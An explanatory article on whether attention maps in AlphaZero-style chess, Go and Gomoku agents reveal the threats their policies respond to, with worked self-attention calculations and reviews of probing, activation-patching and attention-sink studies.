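# Attention maps in board-game agents, and whether they show the threats a policy responds to

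## How AlphaZero-style agents work and where attention enters

An AlphaZero-style agent is a program that learns a board game by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, without human games to copy. The original AlphaZero, developed by DeepMind, reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in 2017. These agents combine a neural network, which quickly evaluates a position, with a search, which tries out continuations before the agent moves. AlphaZero's network was convolutional, a design that favours local patterns. Many later agents use attention instead, or as well. Attention lets each square of the board gather information from every other square, in proportions that the network computes for each position. Researchers can make an attention map by colouring a board according to these proportions, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The map often resembles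 something a player would recognise, such as a rook's lines or a chain of stones.

It is harder to tell whether an attention map shows the threat that a move answers. A threat is something the opponent will gain with the next move or moves unless the player to move prevents it. Whether the map shows it depends largely on which part of the agent found the move and on what the map's colours represent.

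### Policy, value and search

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaZero's network as a function, (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position. The policy network produces p, which gives each legal move a probability. The value network produces v, a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end. The two networks share all but their last few layers.

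Before each move, the agent runs a Monte Carlo tree search made up of many short simulations, so the move it plays may differ from the one the policy network rates highest. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one sequence of possible moves. At every step, it favours moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried, that the policy network assigns a high probability, and that have so far led to positions with good value estimates. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the average value of every move on the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. In match play, it chose the move with the most visits after the search.

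Suppose the opponent threatens checkmate and the policy network gives the only defence a probability of 5%. Early simulations mostly explore other moves and find that they lead to mate. The average values of those moves fall, so later simulations shift towards the defence. The agent then parries the threat despite the low probability its policy network gave the defence.

The visit counts then serve as a lesson. If 480 of 800 visits went to the defence, the search gives that move a probability of 0.6, and training pulls the policy's 0.05 towards it. For every position in a game of self-play the agent keeps the search probabilities π and the final result z (−1, 0 or +1), and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this loss small:

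(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the game's result. The second is smallest when the policy p matches the search's probabilities π, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The updated network plays the next games, where it guides the search better, so the search produces better training targets for the next update. In chess, AlphaZero trained this way for nine hours and 44 million games, and it surpassed Stockfish, then a world-champion engine, after four hours.

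The trained policy network approximates in one pass what the search needed hundreds of evaluations to find. Some later networks learn instead from searches that an earlier model ran. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines one such network from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess.

An attention map comes from a single pass through the network on a single position. If the search selects a different move from the one the policy ranked first, it does so because of positions further down the tree, each of which has its own attention maps.

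### From neighbouring cells to distant ones

A convolutional layer updates each cell of the board from a small window around it, typically three cells by three, and applies the same learned weights everywhere. Silver and colleagues pointed out that this suits Go well, because the rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are adjacent. It suits chess less well, because pawns behave differently on different ranks and a queen can give checkmate from the far side of the board.

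Each layer of a convolutional network combines information only from squares within a small window. Information about h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner, a1, as the Leela developers explain in Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024). AlphaZero's network has enough layers for this, but the squares along the way must carry that information in addition to their own. The developers attributed their convolutional networks' tendency to miss ideas involving distant squares, such as several heavy pieces lined up behind one another, to this limitation. Self-attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind today's language models, links any two squares within one layer, whether they are adjacent or at opposite ends of a bishop's long diagonal.

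In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues put a vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition, into an AlphaZero-style chess agent and trimmed it until it ran as fast as their other networks. It played worse than the original convolutional network. A hybrid of the two designs was about 30 Elo points stronger than the original. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.) Better input features and a better value target together gained up to 180 points, which suggests that their agent needed these changes more than it needed attention.

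Results in Go were similar. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained six-block networks for the small 9×9 board and had each play 2,000 games against versions of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. The all-convolution network won 54.60% of its games and the all-transformer network won 39.85%. The best mixture won 60.80%, using two convolutional blocks followed by one attention block, with that sequence repeated once.

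Ju and colleagues attribute the weakness of pure attention to how poorly it captures local patterns. Speed is another possible explanation, because every player had two seconds per move and the all-transformer network took 8.1 milliseconds per evaluation against 3.1 for the convolutional one, so it could search far fewer positions. But speed can't fully explain the results. Another mixture had the same number of blocks of each kind as the winner and the same running time, yet won only 43.90%. Unlike the winner, it started with an attention block, before any convolution had picked out local shapes.

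*AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2025) describes agents built on vision transformers. They came close to AlphaZero's strength in Gomoku, Othello and Connect 4, though they were not meant to exceed it. Their advantage was that one network could handle several games and board sizes.

In chess, transformers overtook convolutional networks once designers adapted attention to the board. Leela's first transformer was about as strong as its best convolutional network. Its fourth, which was twice the size and had two generations of board-specific changes, was 270 Elo stronger than the convolutional network when both played directly from the policy without search. Transformers also have an advantage with search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran the full Leela engine with each kind of network, playing 2,000 games at each of three time limits, and the transformer version was ahead by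 105 to 112 Elo. KataGo has also adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that this design gives markedly stronger analysis for the same amount of search. Attention is now part of the strongest game networks, so attention maps are available from them even if no one intended to use the maps for explanation.

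### The self-attention calculation

The network holds one vector for each square of the board, called the square's token. Write xᵢ for the token of square i. At each step of attention a square gathers information, and in that role it is the query square; the squares it gathers from are key squares. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, set out the calculation, which goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in three steps. With Q, K and V for three matrices that the network learns in training, the first step gives every pair of squares a score:

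scoreᵢⱼ = (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / √d

Here xᵢQ is the query vector of square i, xⱼK is the key vector of square j, and d is the length of these vectors. The dot product is large when the two point the same way, so Q and K between them settle what a square looks for and what it offers. Division by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The second step, the softmax, turns the scores into shares:

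αᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreᵢₖ)

This αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. For one query square the weights over all key squares add up to 1. On a toy board with three key squares and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises, the other two weights fall, even though nothing about those squares has changed. In the last step the query square collects its information:

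outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (xⱼV)

The vector xⱼV is the value vector of square j, the key square, and is unrelated to the value network. It contains the information passed from that square, and the attention weight only scales it. This is one reason the weight alone does not measure the square's contribution.

These formulas contain no information about where each square is on the board. Leela's transformers therefore add a bias to each score before the softmax, which a small side network generates from a compressed summary of the whole position. The Leela developers call this module smolgen, and Monroe, Eilender and colleagues call it Geometric Attention Bias. It lets the network treat squares a knight's move apart as close together, and adjust these distances as the position opens up or closes. Maps of the final weights show the combined effect of the dot product and this bias.

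Each attention head has its own matrices Q, K and V. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 24 heads in each layer, which process the same tokens in parallel. The layer joins their outputs end to end, passes them through another learned matrix and adds the result to the token. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately and adds its own result. Because every layer adds to the token instead of replacing it (with some rescaling), the token is a running total, known as the residual stream.

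After 15 such layers, the policy network gives each move a score, called a logit, that depends only on the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If an enemy queen on the far edge of the board makes a move necessary, the attention layers have to carry information about the queen to one of those two squares before the move is scored. This is the best reason to expect that attention is related to threats.

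### Drawing a map

To draw an attention map, a researcher picks a layer, a head and a query square, runs the network on a position, and colours every square by the weight it receives from the query square. In Monroe and Chalmers's published maps, the query square is red and the others run from purple for small weights to yellow for large ones. A researcher can instead fix the key square and colour every other square by the weight it gives to that key square.

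Every choice of layer, head and query square gives another picture. For the network of Jenner and colleagues, with 15 layers, 24 heads and 64 squares, one chess position has

15 × 24 × 64 = 23,040

attention maps, each with 64 weights, or about 1.5 million weights in all. Monroe and Chalmers used 32 heads per layer, which makes 30,720 maps per position; they printed eight. Ju and colleagues had fewer to choose from in their Go network for the full 19×19 board. It has three attention blocks of four heads, and with 361 points that still comes to 4,332.

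Ju and colleagues rescaled the values in their maps to run from 0 to 1 and showed higher values in redder colours. This makes the pattern easy to see but hides the size of the weights. If a head spread its attention evenly over a 19×19 board, each point would get less than 0.3%, and a point with a share of 2% could be the reddest on the map.

A token does not always stand for exactly one cell. In Fujita's AlphaViT, each token can start from a patch that overlaps neighbouring patches, and three extra tokens represent the value estimate, the game being played and the option to pass. These three also take part in attention, but they have no position on the board, so a map drawn over the board cannot show their share.

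### The patterns that count as threats

The games in which researchers have drawn these maps differ a good deal in how far apart the parts of a threat can lie.

In Gomoku, two players take turns placing stones, and the first to get five in a row wins. A row of four with an open end therefore threatens to win on the next move and has to be blocked. A double threat is a single move that creates two such threats when the opponent can block only one. Each line of a threat spans only a few cells, so a convolutional network can cover it in a couple of layers.

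Chess threats can span the board. In a fork, one piece attacks two enemy pieces at once, and usually only one can get away. In a mate threat, a player threatens to give checkmate on the next move by attacking the king in a way it cannot escape.

In Go, a group of connected stones comes off the board when enemy stones fill every empty point next to it. In a ladder, one side chases a group in a zigzag that may run from one corner to the other, and a single stone far along the path can decide whether the group escapes. A surrounded group, cut off by the enemy on all sides, survives only if it can secure safe space inside the ring or capture some of the stones around it. When a group forms a large circle, its survival may depend on stones all around that circle.

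In Hex, each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. A virtual connection is a pattern of stones and empty cells that lets a player link two groups even if the opponent moves first. The simplest case is two stones with two empty cells between them, where filling either cell completes the link. The opponent's virtual connections are threats that a player cannot break with a single move inside them.

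Generals.io is an online war game in which players spread armies over a grid and see only the cells near their own territory. Each player has a general and is out of the game if they lose it. The enemy's general starts hidden, so an agent has to infer where it is, and enemy armies may gather out of the agent's sight to attack its own general.

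## The claim that attention keeps a game agent interpretable

Researchers made this claim about video games before anyone made it about board games. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) describe an Atari-playing agent that takes in the screen only through an attention layer. They wrote that the layer's output "allows direct observation of the information used by the agent" to choose its actions, and that the agent could compete with the best models of the time "while still being interpretable".

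Researchers now make similar claims about board-game networks. Monroe and Chalmers count "the interpretability of their attention maps" among the advantages of transformers. Monroe and colleagues say their chess design allows analyses that earlier designs "do not naturally support", though they call their own results preliminary. Ju and colleagues write that attention maps make their Go and Hex agents easier to explain. Other researchers are more doubtful. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for attention heads that follow what a human player cares about, and concludes that "the first-order answer is no". In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues call the internal computation of such networks "largely opaque", and they built extra tools to study Leela's.

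All of these groups had attention weights to look at. They disagree partly because people use "interpretable" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Suppose a Gomoku agent blocks a row of its opponent's stones, and a researcher plots one head's attention map for the cell where the agent played. Someone who calls the agent interpretable because of this map might mean only that researchers can display part of the network. Every network with attention meets that standard, even an untrained one with random parameters.

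They might also mean that the map is plausible, in that it makes sense to a player, perhaps because the enemy row stands out in yellow. This depends partly on who is looking. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) compares a newer Atari agent with the design of Mott and colleagues, and describes some of the older design's maps in Atlantis and James Bond as random and uninterpretable. The paper also points out that the field has no standard benchmark for interpretability, so such disagreements are hard to settle.

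A map is faithful if it matches what the network computed. Here, that means the information gathered from the enemy row made the block more likely. A plausible map can be unfaithful, because later layers may ignore what the head gathered. Studying the map more closely won't reveal this, so a researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the move changes too.

In the most demanding sense, an agent is interpretable if a reader can use the map to predict what it will do better than they could from the board alone. Any Gomoku player can see that a row of three with both ends open needs blocking, so a correct guess there doesn't show that the map helped. It would be stronger evidence if the reader could use the map to predict which of two good blocks the agent will choose, or whether it will still block after a stone elsewhere is moved. Even a faithful map may not help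 with this, because it could correctly show that the enemy row mattered without showing which block the agent will choose.

Mott and colleagues claimed that their attention maps were faithful, and their design gives them a reason to, because the agent sees the screen only through attention. Board-game transformers usually lack this bottleneck. In Leela's networks, for instance, each square's token also bypasses the attention layer through the residual stream.

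### SigmaGo's networks and results

In 2025, Stanford students Emily Xia, Eric Chen and Robin Li trained several AlphaZero-style Gomoku agents for a course project called SigmaGo. They wrote that most game agents rely on convolutional or recurrent networks, which "offer limited transparency into their decision processes", and that transformers ease this problem. They also reported that their attention network detected and answered double threats much more effectively than the others. They proposed hybrids that apply attention to both the board and past positions, and hoped these might need less search and fewer training games "while preserving interpretability".

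To keep training affordable, the students used a 6×6 board on which four in a row wins. They tried rewarding the agent for building rows and penalizing it for letting the opponent build them. This worked fairly well on a 5×5 board, but on a 6×6 board the agent learned to put stones next to each other without trying to win. In the end they rewarded only the result of the game, so the agents had to discover blocking for themselves. Every agent ran 500 search simulations per move. The students compared four networks:

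- The plain CNN has three convolutional layers with 3×3 windows.
- HybridNet has the same three layers, followed by one attention layer with eight heads that covers all 36 cells.
- ResNet follows AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, with 20 blocks of two convolutional layers each. Its convolutions have about 23.6 million weights, against about 93,000 in the plain CNN.
- TemporalNet compresses each of the last five boards into a single vector and applies attention to those five vectors. Its attention weights could show which past board the network drew on, but not which cell.

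A fifth player used search without a network. The students held a tournament of 100 games in which the agents took turns moving first. Each row below gives one agent's win rate against the others.

| | Plain CNN | TemporalNet | HybridNet | ResNet | Search only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridNet | 50.0% | 100.0% | – | 100.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Plain CNN | – | 62.5% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% | 72.4% |
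| TemporalNet | 37.5% | – | 0.0% | 83.3% | 57.1% | 44.5% |
| Search only | 23.1% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 58.3% | – | 39.4% |
| ResNet | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | – | 41.7% | 14.6% |

HybridNet has the best average, and the students concluded that attention made the difference. But HybridNet tied with the plain CNN, and that match comes closest to isolating the effect of attention because the two networks share their convolutional layers.

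That result doesn't prove that attention was useless. On this board, whoever moves first can force a win. The students believed HybridNet had learned to do this and offered $10 to anyone who could beat it when it moved first. If the plain CNN had learned it too, the two would split an alternating match evenly whatever their other differences. Results against the other players are also inconclusive. HybridNet did better than the plain CNN against TemporalNet and worse against search alone. The 100 games were spread over ten pairings, so each match had about ten games, and a gap of ten percentage points is roughly one game.

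ResNet's last place is even weaker evidence. The students attributed it to convolutional networks needing many layers to cover the whole board. But opposite corners of a 6×6 board are five steps apart, and ResNet has 41 convolutional layers, counting the one before its first block. Even the plain CNN's three layers reach three cells in every direction, which is enough to cover any line of four from any cell on it.

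Poor training is a likelier explanation. ResNet lost more games than it won against search with no network, and it sometimes had three in a row and failed to complete the line. The students capped training at 48 hours per network, and one with so many layers probably played fewer games in that time. Small networks learn this version of the game quickly. According to the instructions for the Gomoku framework the students built on, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *AlphaZero Gomoku*, 500 to 1,000 games of self-play, or about two hours, should give a reasonably good model for this board.

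### What SigmaGo shows about threats and interpretability

The students judged how well each agent handled threats by reading through games and playing against the agents. They planned to look for defences against double threats, among other patterns, but gave no counts. In their main example, HybridNet created two chances to complete four in a row and TemporalNet could block only one. This shows HybridNet making a double threat, but the claim was that it also answers them well. The students saw elementary errors, such as leaving an enemy three in a row unblocked, only from ResNet. The plain CNN, which has no attention, avoided them too.

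The students also trained the HybridNet design for a week on a 7×7 board with five in a row, and named the result SigmaZero. Chen played it ten times, losing six games and drawing four. In one game, SigmaZero made a double threat, which guaranteed its win. The students trained no other network on this board, so we can't tell what attention contributed to SigmaZero's strength.

Search complicates all of these observations. If 20 cells are empty, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to play one move and one reply, fewer than the 500 simulations each agent ran. The search doesn't divide its simulations evenly, but on a board this small it can find many immediate wins and necessary blocks with little help from the network. To learn whether attention helped with threats, the students could have let the policy networks of HybridNet and the plain CNN choose moves without search in positions where only one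 cell stops the threat.

The students' evidence on interpretability is weaker. HybridNet produces 8 × 36 = 288 attention maps per position, few enough for someone to look through in an afternoon, but the students printed none of them. They didn't ask anyone to judge a map, test whether a map matched the computation, or predict a move from one. Their evidence therefore supports calling HybridNet interpretable only in the weakest sense, that someone could draw its maps. The maps might also have been hard to read, since three convolutional layers mixed each cell's information with that of its neighbours before attention was applied.

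The word "preserving" is also a problem, because it implies that something was interpretable beforehand. The students can't have meant ordinary convolutional agents, which they had described as lacking transparency, although other researchers had already learned a good deal from such agents.

### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess network has no attention layers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied it with probes, which are small models trained to read a fact off a network's internal values. The network has 20 blocks, and each outputs 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in all. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, the probe is the formula

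P(fact is true) = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the output of one block, w and b are parameters fitted to as many as 100,000 positions, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes most entries of w to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the block's output. McGrath and colleagues then tested the probe on new positions. The fact was true in half of them, so they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. They repeated this for about 200 chess concepts, at every block and at many stages of training. As a control, they trained probes on the raw board input to see what the network's calculations had added.

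One of these concepts is a checkmate threat, meaning that the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the player to move passed. Chess doesn't allow passing, but imagining a pass shows what the opponent is threatening. The probes detected this threat with high accuracy, which rose all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues inferred that the network by itself looks at least one move ahead and takes into account the opponent's moves as well as its own.

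Probes gave a different result for the chess engine Stockfish 8's broader threat score, which combines several kinds of threat and puts a value on each. They predicted that score best from an early block and much less well from later ones. The network may use the information for further calculation and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a linear formula can't recover.

In the same study, McGrath and colleagues summarized each square's 256 numbers with 36 weights and made pictures by colouring the board by one weight at a time. A picture from the third block appears to show how many enemy pieces can move to each square. Others show possible diagonal moves, which reach at most three squares in the first block and further in later ones. These pictures are about as plausible as a good attention map. Most pictures from later blocks remained unexplained, a familiar problem with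 attention heads too.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but the network may not use it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that their method measures correlation, and that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. They also explained why it's hard to test a chess concept by changing the board. Suppose a queen is under attack and also shields its king from the attacker. Moving the queen to safety ends the attack on it but also puts the king in check, so if the network then picks a different move, either change could be the cause.

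### How Leela Zero reads ladders

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) avoided this difficulty by changing values inside Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. The network has 40 convolutional blocks of 256 channels each. A channel holds one number for every point of the board, so it can also be drawn as a picture.

Du first found that information about a point mostly stays at that point from block to block. When Du fed the output of early blocks directly into the last layers of the policy network, the outline of the position was visible from the start, and the best moves stood out by about the tenth block. The design doesn't force the network to keep information in place. Because it mostly does, a researcher can tell which part of the board a location in a channel concerns. Monroe and colleagues present this same property as a strength of their transformer's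 square tokens.

One exception involved some channels that shift the whole board down by one row, which leaves the top edge free for information about passing. Du worked out from the weights of the last layers that good moves in the third row from the bottom should slightly raise the probability of a pass. To test this, Du built a position and tried it in all four orientations. Rotating the board makes no difference in Go, but the network gave passing two to three times the probability in the predicted orientation that it gave in the others. Du's successful prediction of the network's behaviour from its internals meets the most demanding of the four meanings, and it did not involve attention.

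The main experiment concerned ladders. A ladder breaker is a stone in the path that lets the chased group escape, which makes the chase a mistake. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. The policy network gave the chasing move a probability of about 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

Du then used activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the one from another position. Du ran the network on the board without a breaker, inserted values from the board with a breaker, and measured how far the log probability of the chasing move shifted:

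effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

An effect of 0% means the inserted values made no difference, and 100% means they account for the whole gap. Replacing channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 40% to about 6%. This changed 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%.

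Pictures of the channels alone would have been misleading. Du found a few channels that seemed to play the ladder out across the board, as a human would when reading it. They looked like evidence that the network searches ahead internally, but they had no causal role in its evaluation of ladders. When Du moved a stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy network's output changed completely, but channel 118 stayed nearly the same. That channel responds to something about a possible breaker, and other parts of the network must detect the ladder itself.

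Researchers have done similar work on planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and identifies channels that hold the planned path of each box. On a 40×40 level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. The network solved the level after the researchers altered its weights so that the plan could travel further.

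So convolutional agents are less opaque than advocates of attention often assume. Still, Du had much less success tracing where channel 118's information came from than showing that the channel mattered. The search found 154 contributing pieces in the first four blocks, which together reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect. No single number in a convolutional network connects a distant stone to the move, whereas an attention weight connects two particular squares, and the network computes it as part of evaluating a position.

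## What an attention weight measures, and what it leaves out

An attention weight is a number the network uses in its calculation, so an attention map shows part of what the network actually computed. But the information a square receives through attention goes through several more steps before it can affect a move, and the map shows none of them.

### From a weight to a move's score

In a Gomoku position where the opponent has a row that needs blocking, an attention head at the blocking cell computes a weighted sum of value vectors. The layer multiplies this sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

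Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that the order of these steps doesn't matter, because they are all linear. One can apply the output matrix to each value vector first and add afterwards:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) = xⱼVO

O is the part of the output matrix that belongs to this head. A cell therefore contributes the product of its weight αᵢⱼ and its transformed value vector f(xⱼ), but an attention map shows only the weight. Different matrices produce the weight and the vector, so a cell with a large weight may send a small vector, or one that does not favour the block. In Monroe and Chalmers's chess network, each value vector also includes a term that depends only on the positions of the two squares, so part of what a square sends does not depend on the piece on it.

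One head's output can also cancel another's, and later layers transform the total before the policy network calculates the logits.

A rough way to estimate one head's effect on a move is to leave out the later layers. Let the vector u hold the amount by which each entry of the token raises the logit of the block. Then cell j contributes

αᵢⱼ (f(xⱼ) · u)

Unlike an attention weight, this number can be negative and is different for every move, because each move has its own u.

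Whether an attention map can affect a move's logit also depends on the query square. In the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, only the two squares that a move connects feed into its logit, and no information passes between squares after the last attention layer. That layer's maps for the other 62 query squares therefore have no effect on the move's logit, though they can still affect its probability by changing the logits of competing moves.

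### A worked example

In the earlier toy board, cells A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The "push" in the table is f(xⱼ) · u, the amount that each cell would add to the block's logit if it had all of the weight.

| Cell | Score | Weight | Push | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.489 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | −1.0 | −0.090 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.466 |

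Raising a logit by 0.466 multiplies the odds of the move by about 1.6, if the other logits stay the same. A block with a probability of 20% would rise to about 28%. A is by far the brightest cell on the map but has the smallest effect on the logit. B accounts for nearly all of the increase, and C, the darkest cell, has a larger effect than A, in the opposite direction.

A researcher might check B's importance by removing it. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves a total of 0.067 − 0.090, or about −0.02. Masking B before the softmax gives a different total, because the weights of A and C grow to 0.881 and 0.119. The total is then 0.088 − 0.119, or about −0.03.

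That difference is too small to matter, but the same two operations on A give very different results. Setting A's weight to zero lowers the total slightly, from 0.466 to 0.399. Masking A raises B's weight to 0.731 and C's to 0.269, and the total more than doubles, to 1.193. So A seems to support the block slightly in the first experiment and to hold it back in the second. Both results are correct, because zeroing the weight removes only A's own contribution, whereas masking also undoes A's effect on the weights of the other cells. An experiment that "removes attention" to a square is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which operation they used.

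### What a token stands for after earlier layers

In most of the network, B's vector describes more than the stone on B, because earlier layers have already mixed in information from other cells. The example leaves this out.

With convolutions, it is easy to work out how far the mixing can go. Each 3×3 layer extends a token's reach by one cell in every direction, so after n such layers it can draw on an area of

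(2n + 1) × (2n + 1)

cells. A network with three of these layers before its attention, like SigmaGo's HybridNet, has a 7×7 area for each token. From any of the four central cells, that covers the whole of a 6×6 board. From a corner it covers 16 of the 36 cells. If a central cell lights up on the attention map, the information it sends could be about any stone in the game.

The best 9×9 Go network of Ju and colleagues has two convolutional blocks before its first attention block. Each block contains two convolutions, so the token for a point can draw on a 9×9 area around it, which for the centre point is the entire board. Their 19×19 network starts with three such blocks, which widen the area to 13×13, or 169 of the 361 points. If there is also a convolution at the input, as in AlphaZero, the area grows to 15×15, or 225 points. This limit applies only to the tokens entering the first attention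 block. That block connects every point to every other, so by the second, any token may hold information from anywhere on the board. Four of the five maps that Ju and colleagues published come from the second or third attention block.

These areas are upper limits, and networks may use much less. Du found that the convolutional network Leela Zero mostly keeps information about a point at that point. But a reader can't tell from a map how far the mixing went in a particular position.

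Suppose the opponent has three stones in a row, and the convolutions have already recorded in the token of the adjacent empty cell that a row ends there. A later head could get all the information it uses about this threat from that one cell. Its map would then show little weight on the three stones, and a reader might conclude that the network had not detected the threat. A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and take a large weight on one of the stones as a sign of the threat, when the head may be using other information in that stone's token.

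Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly attention weights stop showing which parts of the input a network relies on. They used text, where it is easier to say which part of the input should matter. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the network should rely on "key". It was right 96% of the time. To find which words it relied on, Abnar and Zuidema replaced one word at a time with a blank and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared how this measure and attention weight ranked the words across 2,000 sentences.

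The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third, and it recovered only to 0.29 in the sixth. A first-layer map was a fair guide to which words mattered, but a third-layer map was useless. The results also varied widely between sentences. A board network may not follow the same pattern, especially if it keeps information in place, but researchers who draw a map from a late layer can't assume that the network has kept information in place.

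### When nothing on the board is relevant

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The map therefore looks the same whether a bright square is a strong match for what the head responds to or only the best of several poor matches.

The weights also have to add up to 1, so a head that specializes in one kind of threat must still distribute all of its weight when a position contains no such threat. Giving the weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero can keep it from affecting the head's output much. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives a large share of attention regardless of its content.

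Sinks are sometimes unavoidable, as Ran-Milo (2026) proved for a simple task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. The network reads a sequence that begins with a fixed start token. It has to output the average of the tokens so far when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. A single attention layer that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all of its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger. Any weight on ordinary tokens would disturb the zero output unless the value matrix shrank those tokens to almost nothing, and then the layer couldn't output their average at the trigger. With several layers, at least one must form a sink somewhere.

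Ran-Milo also constructed a layer that solves the task without a sink by using attention weights that don't have to add up to 1. Other researchers have had similar results with practical networks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes several replacements for the softmax that drop this requirement, one of which reduced the sink rate to 0%.

A sink can make an attention map very misleading. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models that answer questions about images. They defined a sink as a piece of the image that lies outside the object in question but receives at least 100 times an even share of the attention. In seven of the models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of all attention to the image at the layer where they were strongest.

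Zhang and colleagues then altered the key vectors of these sinks so that the sinks no longer attracted attention, but left their value vectors unchanged. In one model, InternVL3.5-8B, the brightest spot on the map was never on the object before the change and was on it 72% of the time afterward. The model's accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%. Anyone reading the original maps would have thought the model was ignoring the object, even though it was answering most of the questions about it correctly.

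Readers cannot simply disregard sinks. In the Gemma-4 models in the same study, sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and supplied most of the attention output in their layers, yet they look like any other sink on a map.

The clearest figures for chess come from *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026), which adds a text prompt to one of Leela's networks so that a user can ask for a particular opening or playing strength. Extra attention layers let the board squares gather information from the words of the prompt. For each of 256 examples, Siu and Istead averaged the weights over heads and squares and checked whether the largest went to the first token of the prompt. In most layers it did in more than 90% of examples, and in layers 8 and 13 and the part that adjusts the final policy, it did in all of them. The exceptions were layers 2 and 14, at about 1% and 0%.

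The first token is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the start of a player's name, and there is no obvious reason for it to matter most. The weights were also almost identical for every square of the board, so a map could hardly show which words mattered for which squares. Siu and Istead tried to fix this by masking the unused space after the prompt, but this made the network slightly worse, and adding a gate to the attention output didn't make up the difference.

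Sinks were a poor guide to which parts of this network were active. Neither layer 14 nor layer 2 had a sink, but layer 14 changed the chess calculation more than any other layer, while layer 2 changed it very little. The part that adjusts the final policy had a sink for every prompt and still made large changes, although some of these may come from its other components.

These figures concern attention from the board to a text prompt, so they don't show that attention between squares has sinks. A board has no first word to act as a sink, but a quiet corner square could do so if its value vector were small. To find out, a researcher has to look at the value vectors as well as the weights.

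### Weighting by the size of the value vector

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a map that multiplies each token's attention weight by the length of its transformed value vector, giving ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. They tried it on BERT, a language model, with 992 passages from Wikipedia.

BERT's input contains a separator token that marks the end of each passage. Earlier researchers were puzzled that this token received very large weights, since changing them made no difference to BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's value vectors were small, and that they tended to be smaller where the weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). The product of weight and vector was therefore small, and the separator almost disappeared from the new map. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06, so a word's weight was almost no guide to the size of its vector. In one head,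 the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the new maps on a task with known answers: matching each English word in a German-to-English translation system to the German word it came from. The weighted lengths gave more accurate matches than the weights alone.

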